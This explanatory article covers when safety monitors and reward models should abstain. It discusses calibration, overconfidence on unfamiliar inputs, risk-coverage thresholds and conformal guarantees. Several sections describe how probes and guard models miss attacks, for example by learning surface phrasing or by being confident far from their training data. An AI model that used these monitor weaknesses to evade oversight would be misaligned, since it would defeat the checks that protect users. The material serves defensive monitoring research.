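# Can safety monitors and reward models know when to abstain?

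## What does it mean for a monitor or reward model to abstain?

A safety monitor is a trained classifier that uses a language model's input text, output text or internal activations to flag unsafe content. A reward model scores responses. Developers fit it to human preferences, then use its scores to train a language model or to pick the best of several answers. Both return a number for every input. A monitor gives a page of random characters a probability of being unsafe, just as it does for a request to build a bomb, and the operator can't tell from the format that one of these numbers may be worthless. A monitor or reward model abstains when it withholds its verdict or score, so that the case goes to a person, a stronger model or a default rule.

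The idea of letting a model abstain is much older than language models. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces it to papers by Chow and Hellman in 1970. The paper describes such a system as a predictor combined with a "rejector", which decides whether to release each prediction. A perfect rejector would compare each prediction with the correct answer. The correct answer isn't available when the system is running, so a real rejector has to estimate whether the prediction is right, usually based on the same training data as the predictor it checks.

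### How a text becomes a number

A guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, is a language model fine-tuned as a safety monitor to label prompts or responses safe or unsafe. The operator gives it an instruction, a list of forbidden categories and the text to judge, and the next word it generates is the verdict. To choose that word, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) convert the logits z of the two label words into probabilities that sum to one, ignoring all other tokens.

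p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

Logits of 3 for "unsafe" and 1 for "safe" give "unsafe" a probability of 0.88. The two probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, which leaves no probability for "neither". They also don't show whether both words were improbable continuations before the rescaling.

A probe does the same job without a second language model. As a language model processes a text, it represents each token at each layer by a long list of numbers, its activations, and a probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as its input. In the simplest version that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe, the probe multiplies the activations x_j of each token by a learned set of weights w, averages over the n tokens, adds a constant b, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid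 function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)):

p(unsafe) = sigmoid((1/n) Σ w·x_j + b)

A probe reads activations that the monitored model already computes, so it adds very little computation. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that probes need about a millionth of the computation that language-model monitors do. Google already uses probes in Gemini to detect people seeking help with cyberattacks.

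Reward models start from comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt, A and B, and picks the better one. The usual assumption, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is that the probability of each choice depends on the difference between two hidden scores:

p(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Training adjusts the scores r to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the annotator's choice. If r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1, the model gives A a 73% chance of winning, and the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing, and a score of 2 on its own does not indicate how far to trust it. A reward model therefore needs additional information to abstain. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for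 comparing ways to measure reward uncertainty, puts an interval around each score and counts a preference as confident only if the two intervals do not overlap. Scores of 2 and 1 pass this test with a margin of 0.3 on each side and fail it with a margin of 0.8.

### Ambiguous, hard and unfamiliar cases

A monitor or reward model may withhold a verdict for three different reasons. The first is that the case is ambiguous. Suppose somebody writes "you're dead tomorrow" to a person who may be a chess opponent or a former partner. Two careful moderators who saw only the message could reach opposite verdicts, and labelling a thousand more like it would only measure the disagreement more precisely. Rules also vary, and Mazzoni and Failla (2026) point out in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* that the same expression can call for different decisions in different communities.

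A case may also be familiar but hard. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a benchmark that tests general-purpose language models and guard models on the same moderation items, gives the example of a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. The correct label is clear, and hostility towards a group is one of the most familiar subjects in moderation, but the sentence contains no slur. OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, did not flag it, while two other models of similar size did. The counterpart in Hendrickx and colleagues' more abstract setting is a model too simple for the true rule, such as a straight line fitted to a curved boundary. They group this with ambiguity because in both cases the model fails on inputs that its training data covers.

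Finally, the case may be unlike anything in training. Suppose developers train a probe on short prompts, and a user then submits a very long document with a request for attack code somewhere in the middle. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs fail to generalize to long ones. No training set covers every situation, and situations change over time. Attackers also build strange inputs on purpose, which is probably a worse problem for safety monitors.

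Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the thing itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili would answer fifty-fifty both times, but a dictionary would settle only the question about the word. Ambiguous cases are aleatoric, and unfamiliar ones are epistemic because the right training data would make them familiar. Hard cases are harder to classify. Hüllermeier and Waegeman count doubt about the right type of model as epistemic because a better model would remove it, though more data for the same model might not.

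Whether uncertainty is irreducible also depends on what the moderator can see. The message about tomorrow may stop being ambiguous once the moderator sees the whole conversation. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and finds contradictions in the distinction itself. The distinction is still useful for deciding what to do next, since an ambiguous case calls for more context, a hard one for a better model, and an unfamiliar one for new training data. The single probability that a guard model returns does not separate these cases. An unfamiliar input may not even get a probability near 0.5, because classifiers are often most confident where they have no data.

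### New style and new content

Inputs can be unfamiliar in two ways. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the inputs while the rule connecting them to labels stays the same. Under semantic shift, new classes appear. In the examples from *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024), a vision system that now has to work at night faces covariate shift, and one that is shown a bicycle for the first time faces semantic shift. For text, *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) gives the example of moving from IMDB film reviews to GoodReads book reviews, where the words of praise stay much the same but the vocabulary around them changes. In moderation, old insults in new slang would be mostly a change of style, while a kind of fraud that did not exist when annotators labelled the data would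 be new content.

The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) concludes that a model should make no prediction under semantic shift. This is clearly right for an animal classifier given a picture of a bicycle, since every available answer is wrong. It is less clear for a guard model with only two labels, because a new kind of harm still has a correct label, "unsafe". The guard might choose that label by luck or by sensible generalisation, or it might equally choose "safe". Google's guard model ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50.2% of the harmful items in Hu's tests, and most of the harmful items in one benchmark with a much broader list of harms.

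### Calibration and ranking

Confidence here means the probability that a classifier gives to the label it chose. A threshold on confidence can work only if confidence is informative, which can be judged by two standards.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the verdicts. Suppose a guard gives 100 verdicts. Sixty have an average confidence of 0.95, and 48 of them (80%) are correct. The other 40 have an average confidence of 0.65, and 24 of them (60%) are correct. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, or 11%. Liu and colleagues measured nine guard models and found them generally overconfident.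 The lowest average ECE was 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on responses.

A good ranking puts the cases that belong at the bottom of the list there. One measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random unfamiliar input as more unusual than a random familiar one. If three unfamiliar inputs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four familiar ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, then ten of the twelve unfamiliar-familiar pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. The same calculation works for harmful against harmless inputs, or for wrong verdicts against correct ones.

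AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but an operator uses only one, so researchers also report the false-positive rate at 95% detection. If a threshold that catches 190 of 200 unfamiliar inputs also flags 3,000 of 10,000 familiar ones, that rate is 30%. (Papers differ on which group counts as the positives, so their figures are not always comparable.) Safety researchers often fix the false-positive rate instead and report the share of harmful inputs caught, which can be low even when AUROC is high. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports on a deployed safety classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 that caught only 30% of harmful prompts when its threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless ones. McKenzie and colleagues chose a probe design with an AUROC above 0.95 on development data, but on test data their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes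 conversations at the same 1% false-positive rate.

A guard can be well calibrated without ranking its correct verdicts above its wrong ones, and vice versa. A guard that is right 80% of the time and gives every verdict a confidence of 0.8 has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its confidence is useless for deciding which verdicts to check. A guard that gives 0.99 to every correct verdict and 0.98 to every wrong one is badly calibrated if it errs often, yet abstaining whenever its confidence is below 0.985 would remove all its errors.

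Real systems can also have similar calibration but differ in how well their confidence identifies errors. In Hu's tests, OLMo-2-7B and the larger Qwen2.5-32B had almost the same expected calibration error (ECE), 0.127 and 0.126. When reviewers took over the half of the items with the lowest confidence, the error rate on the rest fell from 32% to 25% for OLMo, and from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen. Temperature scaling, the standard repair for overconfidence, would not have helped OLMo here. It divides every logit by one fitted constant, which makes extreme probabilities less extreme but keeps them in the same order. Hu found that it cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing the ranking of any item.

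Mazzoni and Failla found a starker case with Jev and Laya, two models that return a choice and a confidence instead of free text. The models had to name the exact rule in Facebook's hate-speech policy that a sentence violated. Laya did slightly better on the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and correctness. But among answers given with a confidence of at least 0.8, Jev was right 75.8% of the time and Laya 27.9%. Laya was right only 22% of the time overall and seldom confident, and a system that is usually wrong and usually unsure does quite well on the Brier score. For abstention, ranking matters more than calibration because it determines which cases go to review. Calibration matters when an operator wants the threshold to correspond to an actual probability of being right, as in "act only above 95%".

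### What happens to the case

Human reviewers are the obvious choice for deciding the cases a monitor abstains on, but they are also the scarcest. A stronger model costs less. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on their probe's score. Their system passes prompts below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and lets a full language model decide the rest. With about 8% of prompts going to the language model, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars are wide. McKenzie and colleagues send on the cases whose scores are closest to the median. They chose the median over the more natural 0.5 because their probes were imperfectly calibrated, so a score of 0.5 did not mark the point of greatest doubt.

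When a monitor abstains and neither a person nor a second model is available, the system has to either block or pass the request by default. Blocking hurts honest users with unusual requests, such as security engineers whose questions look much like an attacker's, but passing lets attackers through if they write something odd enough to trigger the abstention. A reward model used in training can also withhold some or all of the reward. *RewardUQ* lists work that drops uncertain samples and work that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, so that the language model gains less from responses that are hard to score reliably.

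The decision to abstain can come from outside the model or from within it. Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026), in *GLiDE*, a family of models that choose among listed options, use "deferral" when the calling application applies a threshold to the finished probabilities. They use "explicit abstention" when the model has learned to select an "I don't know" option. *READY or Not* (2026), on AI agents in companies, separates the two for a related reason: "indeterminate" can be the correct result of a task, whereas sending a finished result to a human reviewer is a decision about deployment. An operator can change a threshold at any time without retraining the model. According to *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026), the advantage of a learned option is that ambiguous examples shape the model's internal representation during training. A system can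 use both. But a learned option requires training examples for "I don't know", and people can't supply examples of situations they haven't foreseen.

Three families of methods try to do better. Selective prediction keeps the classifier but releases its answer only when a confidence score passes a threshold, which leaves some inputs unanswered but reduces errors among the rest. Open-set recognition sorts inputs into known classes and rejects those that belong to none. Likelihood methods train a generative model on familiar inputs and reject any input to which that model assigns a low probability. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) warns that some such models give unseen kinds of input higher likelihoods than familiar ones. A likelihood filter also doesn't use the classifier's answer. It may reject the strange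 document, but it would accept the message about tomorrow because that message is in ordinary English.

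## Why are classifiers confident on inputs unlike their training data?

A classifier trained on handwritten digits has ten possible answers. When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave one such classifier images of random noise, it assigned an average probability of 91% to the digit it predicted (*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, 2016). This happens for several reasons, and the simplest is the last step of the classifier's calculation.

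### The softmax

The softmax function turns the logits z_1 to z_K of K classes into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

With two classes, this is the guard-model formula from the previous section. With any number of classes, their probabilities sum to 1, even if the input matches none of them. Such an input may well get low logits for every class, but subtracting 10 from every logit divides the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Logits of −7 and −9 give the first class a probability of 0.88, just as logits of 3 and 1 do.

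A classifier could still have low confidence if it gave every class about the same logit. This rarely happens by chance, because the exponential in the softmax turns small differences between logits into large differences in probability. A gap of 3 between two logits gives odds of about 20 to 1.

Liu and colleagues gave several guard models a message consisting of a single space. WildGuard, an open guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, assigned "safe" a probability of 99.5%. Llama Guard 3 assigned it 90.5%, and one of NVIDIA's Aegis guards 29.4%. A blank message contains no evidence either way, so these figures mostly reflect each guard's default leaning, although "safe" is arguably the right label.

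### Distance from the boundary

The logits themselves also behave badly far from the data. Take a monitor with two features, both measured relative to the average training prompt: a, the amount of attack vocabulary, and b, the amount of classroom language. Suppose that training produced the rule

p(unsafe) = sigmoid(3a − 2b)

and that no training prompt lay further than 1 from the average. A prompt at a = 0.8, b = 0.6 is at the edge of the data and gets sigmoid(1.2) = 0.77. A prompt at a = 8, b = 6 has the same mixture of features but is ten times further out than anything in training. It gets sigmoid(12) = 0.999994, whereas no training prompt could get more than 0.97.

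The classifier is unsure only about prompts near the boundary, the line where 3a = 2b. The strip where its confidence is below 95% has the same width everywhere, so it covers a smaller share of directions farther from the origin, falling from 61% at a distance of 1 to 5% at a distance of 10.

Deep networks have more complicated boundaries, but many have the same problem. They often use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that in almost every direction, a ReLU network's confidence gets arbitrarily close to 1 if the input moves far enough from the training data.

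The proof uses the fact that each unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies and adds, so its logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. The on-off patterns divide the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions. These regions are convex, so a straight line never re-enters one it has left. An input moving outwards along a straight line therefore crosses a limited number of regions and then stays in the last one. There, every logit changes at a constant rate. The logit with the largest slope rises further and further above the others, so its softmax probability approaches 1. The argument fails only if two classes have exactly the same slope, which is extremely unlikely in a normally trained network.

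Even a network with two ReLU units can be confident far from its training data. Let its logit of "unsafe" over "safe" be 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1), with training data between x = 0 and x = 2. The logit rises to 2 at x = 1, then falls by 1 each time x increases by 1, because both units are now active. Beyond x = 2, the logit continues along the line that training fitted between 1 and 2. At x = 10 it is −7, so the network assigns "safe" a probability of 99.9%.

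Hein and colleagues checked the theorem by multiplying the pixel values of random-noise images until a classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three classifiers of colour images. Pixels have a maximum value, so the theorem does not strictly apply to images. But when the researchers capped the enlarged values at that maximum, the classifiers were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

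The theorem applies less directly to text, because a prompt can't be multiplied by a number and language models contain attention and normalisation layers, which are not piecewise linear. For text monitors, the result is mainly a warning that fitting the training data well does not make a network tend to be unsure on inputs unlike that data.

Not all classifiers are overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. The same paper shows that a radial basis function network, which scores an input by its closeness to stored examples, gives all classes nearly equal probability when the input is far from every example. But a useful measure of distance is hard to find. Comparing raw pixels does not provide one, so researchers usually measure distance between the features that a deep network computes from the pixels.

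### New inputs with old features

A classifier can also be confident on unfamiliar inputs because of feature collapse, in which the network gives those inputs the same features as its training data. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) trained a network to separate two clusters of points in a plane, then ran a grid of unrelated points through it. The network mapped the whole plane onto a single line, since position along that line was enough to tell the clusters apart. As a result, a point that had been far from both clusters landed on top of one of them.

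Let h be the part of the network that computes features. If h(x) = h(x′) for a new input x and a familiar input x′, then s(h(x)) = s(h(x′)) for every score s, so no later step that uses only these features can tell the two inputs apart. This applies to the softmax, any distance between features, and any other detector built on them.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tests a classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks with images of dogs. A classifier can tell cats from trucks without any feature that separates cats from dogs, and a distance measure on the features detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Bigger models trained on more varied images learn more features, but slowly. Li and colleagues also trained a detector on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar objects, which no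 real system would have. Even with features from a very large model pre-trained on internet-scale data, the detector's AUROC stayed below 0.95 on a difficult test set.

One fix is to make the network roughly preserve distances, so that inputs far apart cannot end up with nearly the same features. With this constraint, van Amersfoort and colleagues raised the AUROC from 0.498 to 0.959 for distinguishing photographs of house numbers from the familiar photographs of animals and vehicles. They also changed the network's architecture, so the constraint may not explain the whole improvement. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) treats the constraint as necessary for measuring epistemic uncertainty by the distance between features. It is less obvious which distances a text monitor should preserve, since adding "not" to a sentence adds only three letters but reverses the meaning.

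Text monitors can also miss relevant differences between inputs because they learn shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training data but have little to do with harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that separated harmful requests from ordinary ones with over 98% accuracy. They then had GPT-4o turn the harmful requests into harmless ones of the same form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes labelled only 8% to 37% of these correctly. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless content, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%, so the probes had largely learned how harmful requests were phrased. On two collections of harmful requests outside their training data, the probes caught 43% at best and in some cases almost none.

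The way researchers assemble training data encourages confidence on unfamiliar inputs. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) pooled 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary prompts. Most contained only one of the two labels, so a probe that recognised the source could usually infer the label, and a simple classifier identified the source 96.6% of the time. The probe's AUROC was 0.996 when every dataset appeared in both training and test data, but 0.912 when Fomin held out whole datasets. Between 28% and 44% of the most heavily weighted features depended on a particular dataset being in the training data. However, removing 14 such features barely changed the result, and Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap.

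Neither study reports how confident the probes were about the attacks they missed. But a probe that relies mainly on phrasing will score a new attack in everyday language much like the everyday requests it was trained on, which it classifies confidently.

### The maximum softmax probability

For all these faults, softmax confidence does contain some information about unfamiliarity. The digit classifier gave noise 91% on average but usually gave real digits even more. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore proposed ranking inputs by the probability of the predicted class, which researchers now call the maximum softmax probability. They tested it both for finding a classifier's mistakes and for finding inputs from a different source. These are some of their results on the second task:

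| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Mean confidence on unfamiliar inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 91% | 0.90 |
| Photographs of ten kinds of object | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 0.95 |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 62% | 0.95 |
| 15 newsgroup subjects | 5 other subjects | 65% | 0.75 |
| Newspaper text (tagging parts of speech) | Weblogs | 93% | 0.61 |

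The method has remained the reference point because it needs no further training and no examples of unfamiliar inputs, only a number that the classifier already produces. It is also hard to beat. Li and colleagues, who think the whole approach is misguided, still call it highly competitive.

They object that uncertainty scores measure doubt about which known class is right, when the operator wants to know whether the input belongs to any of them. Familiar photographs that show several objects get low confidence, and uncertainty scores separated them from unfamiliar photographs with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Many unfamiliar photographs also get high confidence. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar photographs accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones, averaged over 14 models. The failure was worse on text, where a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another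 accepted over 92% of the examples from two other datasets. However, one of those datasets uses the same three labels as the training data, so a confident answer on it may have been correct.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant, the temperature T. Developers take fresh labelled examples and choose the T that minimises the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. A T above 1 lowers confidence, and no T changes the predicted class. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the idea to a test of calibration that David Cox published in 1958. Temperature scaling became popular for neural networks through *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which found it the simplest method and often the most effective.

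For a classifier with two labels, no T changes the ranking of inputs by confidence either. Let d be the gap between the larger and the smaller logit, so that confidence is sigmoid(d/T). The proof takes two lines:

If d₁ > d₂, then d₁/T > d₂/T, because T is positive.  
Then sigmoid(d₁/T) > sigmoid(d₂/T), because the sigmoid always increases.

The 5% of inputs on which a monitor is least confident are therefore the same at every temperature. In the two-feature example, setting T to 2 lowers the confidence from 0.77 to 0.65 on the prompt at the edge of the data and from 0.999994 to 0.998 on the distant one. The result also holds for a reward model choosing between two responses. With three or more classes, the order can change. Logits of 2.2, 0 and 0 give more confidence than logits of 1, 0 and −20 when T is 1 (0.82 against 0.73), but less when T is 2 (0.60 against 0.62).

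### Guard models and reward models

Liu and colleagues audited nine guard models on twelve benchmarks and found that these monitors can be poorly calibrated. The highest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 28.5% on prompts, about twice the lowest, and 28.0% on responses, more than twice the lowest. Three of the nine models were not generally overconfident, but most verdicts from Llama Guard and WildGuard had a confidence above 90%.

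The averages combine very different results. The first Llama Guard had a calibration error of 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation benchmark and 68.1% on HarmBench, where every prompt is harmful. Confidence in a two-label verdict is always at least 50%, so a guard that labelled every prompt correctly but with low confidence would have an error of at most 50%. Llama Guard must therefore have labelled a large share of the harmful requests safe.

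On prompts disguised by jailbreak attacks, the expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 34.9% to 69.3%. WildGuard had the lowest ECE, and its error was probably mostly underconfidence, though Liu and colleagues take it as a sign of unreliability. WildGuard's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) on these prompts was 92.8%, which means that about 87% of its verdicts were right if all the prompts were harmful, as the design of the test suggests. Overconfidence can add no more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts, here 13 points, so underconfidence would have to account for most of the 34.9%. ECE counts both in the same way, although underconfidence in a correct verdict wastes reviewers' time, which is a much smaller problem than confidently passing an attack.

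Temperature scaling helped little, since a single temperature can't correct both overconfidence on one dataset and underconfidence on another. Fitting the temperature on one small benchmark reduced the average calibration error on prompts from 28.5% to 26.3% for Llama Guard and from 14.4% to 14.0% for WildGuard. For a third guard, MD-Judge, it raised the calibration error on responses from 11.4% to 14.5%.

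*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (Pikus, LeVine and colleagues, 2023) provides early evidence on reward models. The researchers had one open reward model compare summaries after they garbled the text by randomly inserting, deleting and replacing words. Accuracy fell as the garbling increased, and garbling the summaries reduced it more than garbling the prompts. With mildly garbled summaries, accuracy dropped faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident. With heavily garbled ones, confidence also fell sharply, and calibration was better than on clean text, presumably because two strings of near-random words get similar scores. As the researchers acknowledge, random words only crudely approximate the shifts that a reward model meets in use. Still, the mild case is more worrying, because a language model in training is more likely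 to produce fluent text that is slightly off than a jumble of words.

Pikus and colleagues also tried a detector that uses the level of the two scores as well as their difference. The energy score, −log(exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))), is low when at least one response scores highly. Scores of 5 and 4 give the same 73% confidence as scores of −5 and −6, but the energies are −5.3 and 4.7. Energy detected garbled text better than confidence did. The usual training loss does not guarantee this because it ignores the level of the scores, so a high energy may be due to the prompt's topic rather than how unusual the prompt is.

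## How does a reject option work, and does it hold when the inputs change?

A reject option needs a threshold, and the most direct way to find one is to put a price on each outcome. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits this cost-based model to Chow's 1970 paper. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer nothing and an abstention c, and let p be the probability of the most likely label. Answering costs 1 − p on average and abstaining costs c, so answering is cheaper when 1 − p < c. This gives Chow's rule:

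answer if p > 1 − c

If a review is a fifth as bad as an error, the classifier should answer only when p, the probability of its most likely label, is above 80%. A reward model choosing between two responses reaches 80% when their scores differ by 1.39. With two labels, p is never below 50%, so abstaining is never better than answering if a review is at least half as bad as an error.

### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

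Passing an attack is usually much worse than blocking a harmless prompt. Suppose that a miss costs 20, a false alarm 1 and a review 0.5, and let q be the probability that a prompt is harmful. The average cost of each action is:

- pass: 20q
- block: 1 − q
- review: 0.5

The monitor should pass prompts with q below 2.5%, because passing then has a lower expected loss than review (20q < 0.5). It should block prompts with q above 50%, where blocking has a lower expected loss than review (1 − q < 0.5), and send the rest to review.

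A single confidence threshold can't reproduce this rule, because the rule requires 97.5% confidence in "safe" to pass a prompt but only 50% confidence in "unsafe" to block one. With a threshold of 90%, the monitor would send a prompt with an 80% chance of harm to review, even though blocking it has an expected loss of only 0.2, compared with 0.5 for review. It would also pass a prompt with a 5% chance of harm, for an expected loss of 1.

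If nobody is available to review, the monitor should pass prompts below 1/21, or 4.8%, and block the rest. At that threshold, passing and blocking each have an expected loss of 0.95, so a review with a loss above 0.95 is never worthwhile. The calculation assumes that reviewers are always right. If they aren't, the average loss from their mistakes should be added to the loss assigned to a review.

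These thresholds depend on accurate probabilities. Suppose a guard model estimates a 1% chance of harm for each prompt in a group where 10% are harmful. It passes them all, for an average loss of 2 per prompt, four times the loss from reviewing them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. An operator who distrusts the probabilities can also use them only to rank inputs, and pick the threshold by counting errors on labelled data.

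### Coverage, selective risk and the curve between them

For a selective classifier, one that can abstain, let g(x) be 1 if it answers input x and 0 if it abstains. Coverage is the average of g(x). Selective risk is the error rate among the answers:

selective risk = average of (error × g(x)) / coverage

Take ten verdicts in order of confidence, of which the fourth, eighth and tenth are wrong. Lowering the threshold one verdict at a time gives these figures:

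| Coverage | Newly answered verdict | Errors so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | right | 0 | 0% |
| 20% | right | 0 | 0% |
| 30% | right | 0 | 0% |
| 40% | wrong | 1 | 25% |
| 50% | right | 1 | 20% |
| 60% | right | 1 | 17% |
| 70% | right | 1 | 14% |
| 80% | wrong | 2 | 25% |
| 90% | right | 2 | 22% |
| 100% | wrong | 3 | 30% |

Plotting the last column against the first gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under it (AURC) summarises the curve in one number. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) computes AURC as the plain average of the risks, which is 0.153 here. A perfect order would put the three errors last and score 0.065. A random order would average 0.30, the classifier's overall error rate.

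A more accurate classifier gets a lower AURC even if its confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) separates accuracy from the quality of the confidence ranking with a normalised AURC, which is 0 when every right answer ranks above every wrong one and 1 when the ranking is random. In the example, it is (0.153 − 0.065) / (0.30 − 0.065), or about 0.38.

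Selective risk does not have to fall as coverage falls. In the example, cutting coverage from 70% to 40% raises the risk from 14% to 25%, because the fourth verdict is a confident mistake that makes up a larger share of the accepted verdicts as correct ones drop out. An attack that looks exactly like ordinary traffic has this effect on a monitor.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A threshold that gave 1% errors on a labelled sample may have been lucky. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, choose it so that the true selective risk stays below a target r* with probability at least 1 − δ. They take a trained classifier, any confidence score and m labelled examples, then search for the threshold:

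1. Sort the examples by confidence and start with a threshold near the middle.
2. Count the verdicts above the threshold (n) and the errors among them (k).
3. Calculate an upper bound b on the true error rate from n and k.
4. If b is below r*, try a lower threshold, which answers more. Otherwise, try a higher one.
5. Repeat about log₂ m times, halving the range each time.

The bound b is the error rate at which k errors or fewer among n verdicts would have only a small probability δ′:

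Σ C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ′, summing over j from 0 to k

Here δ′ is δ divided by the number of steps, since each step is another chance to be wrong. With 1,000 labelled prompts and δ of 5%, the search takes ten steps and δ′ is 0.5%. If a threshold accepts 500 verdicts of which 5 are wrong, the observed risk is 1% but the bound is about 2.8%. To certify a risk below 1%, the operator would need 528 accepted verdicts with no errors.

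Geifman and El-Yaniv set δ to 0.1% and used about 5,000 labelled photographs of ten kinds of object. On fresh photographs, accuracy at full coverage was about 93.5%.

| Target risk | Observed risk | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| 5% | 4.86% | 96.0% |

The bound holds for any confidence score, but a bad score reduces coverage. The maximum softmax probability did at least as well as a score based on running the network many times with random units switched off. The two were nearly equal on small images, but on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the error rate at 60% coverage was 10% with the softmax score and more than 20% with the other.

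The proof sketch treats each threshold as fixed in advance, but the search uses the labels to choose later thresholds. Gogulapati avoids this problem by listing every candidate threshold before using any calibration label and dividing δ among all of them, which makes each bound wider.

### Training the classifier to abstain

A classifier that will skip a fifth of its inputs doesn't need to learn how to classify them. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) illustrates this with two students preparing for an exam in which each will answer five questions out of ten. The student who studies only the five easiest topics will probably get a higher grade than the one who studies all ten.

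SelectiveNet is a network with three outputs on a shared body. One output predicts the label, and another, between 0 and 1, decides whether to answer. For a target coverage t, training minimises

selective risk + 32 · max(0, t − coverage)²

The second term penalizes the network for answering too little, because it could otherwise reduce its risk by answering almost nothing. The third output, used only during training, predicts the label for every training example. Without this output, the network would settle on an easy subset, often the wrong one, before it had learned useful features.

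Even so, a network trained for 75% coverage answered 80% of new images. The researchers correct this by adjusting the threshold on unlabelled images until the network answers the intended share. After this correction, SelectiveNet had an error rate of 0.86% at 80% coverage on the same ten kinds of object, compared with 1.05% for an ordinary network with a softmax threshold. At 95% coverage, the error rates were 4.16% and 4.55%.

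The gain is real but small, and the model must be trained separately for each target coverage. The selection output learns from the training data which familiar inputs are hard, but no term in the loss determines its value on unfamiliar inputs, so it may be as confidently wrong there as the softmax.

### What conformal risk control adds

The guarantees so far concern an error rate, but an operator may want to limit something else, such as the number of harmful prompts that pass. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) handles any bounded loss that can only fall as the system becomes more cautious. Let the loss be 1 if a harmful prompt passes without a block or a review, and 0 otherwise. Sending more prompts to review can only reduce it. With n labelled prompts and a limit α, the operator picks the least cautious setting for which

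(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 prompts and a limit of 1%, the monitor may miss at most nine, because the next prompt is counted as a possible miss and (9 + 1)/(999 + 1) is 1%. If the next prompt is statistically no different from the 999, it is equally likely to be any one of the thousand, so its chance of being a miss is at most 1%. This calculation is simpler than a binomial bound, but its guarantee is weaker because it holds on average over possible calibration samples, whereas Geifman and El-Yaniv's holds for all but a small share of them.

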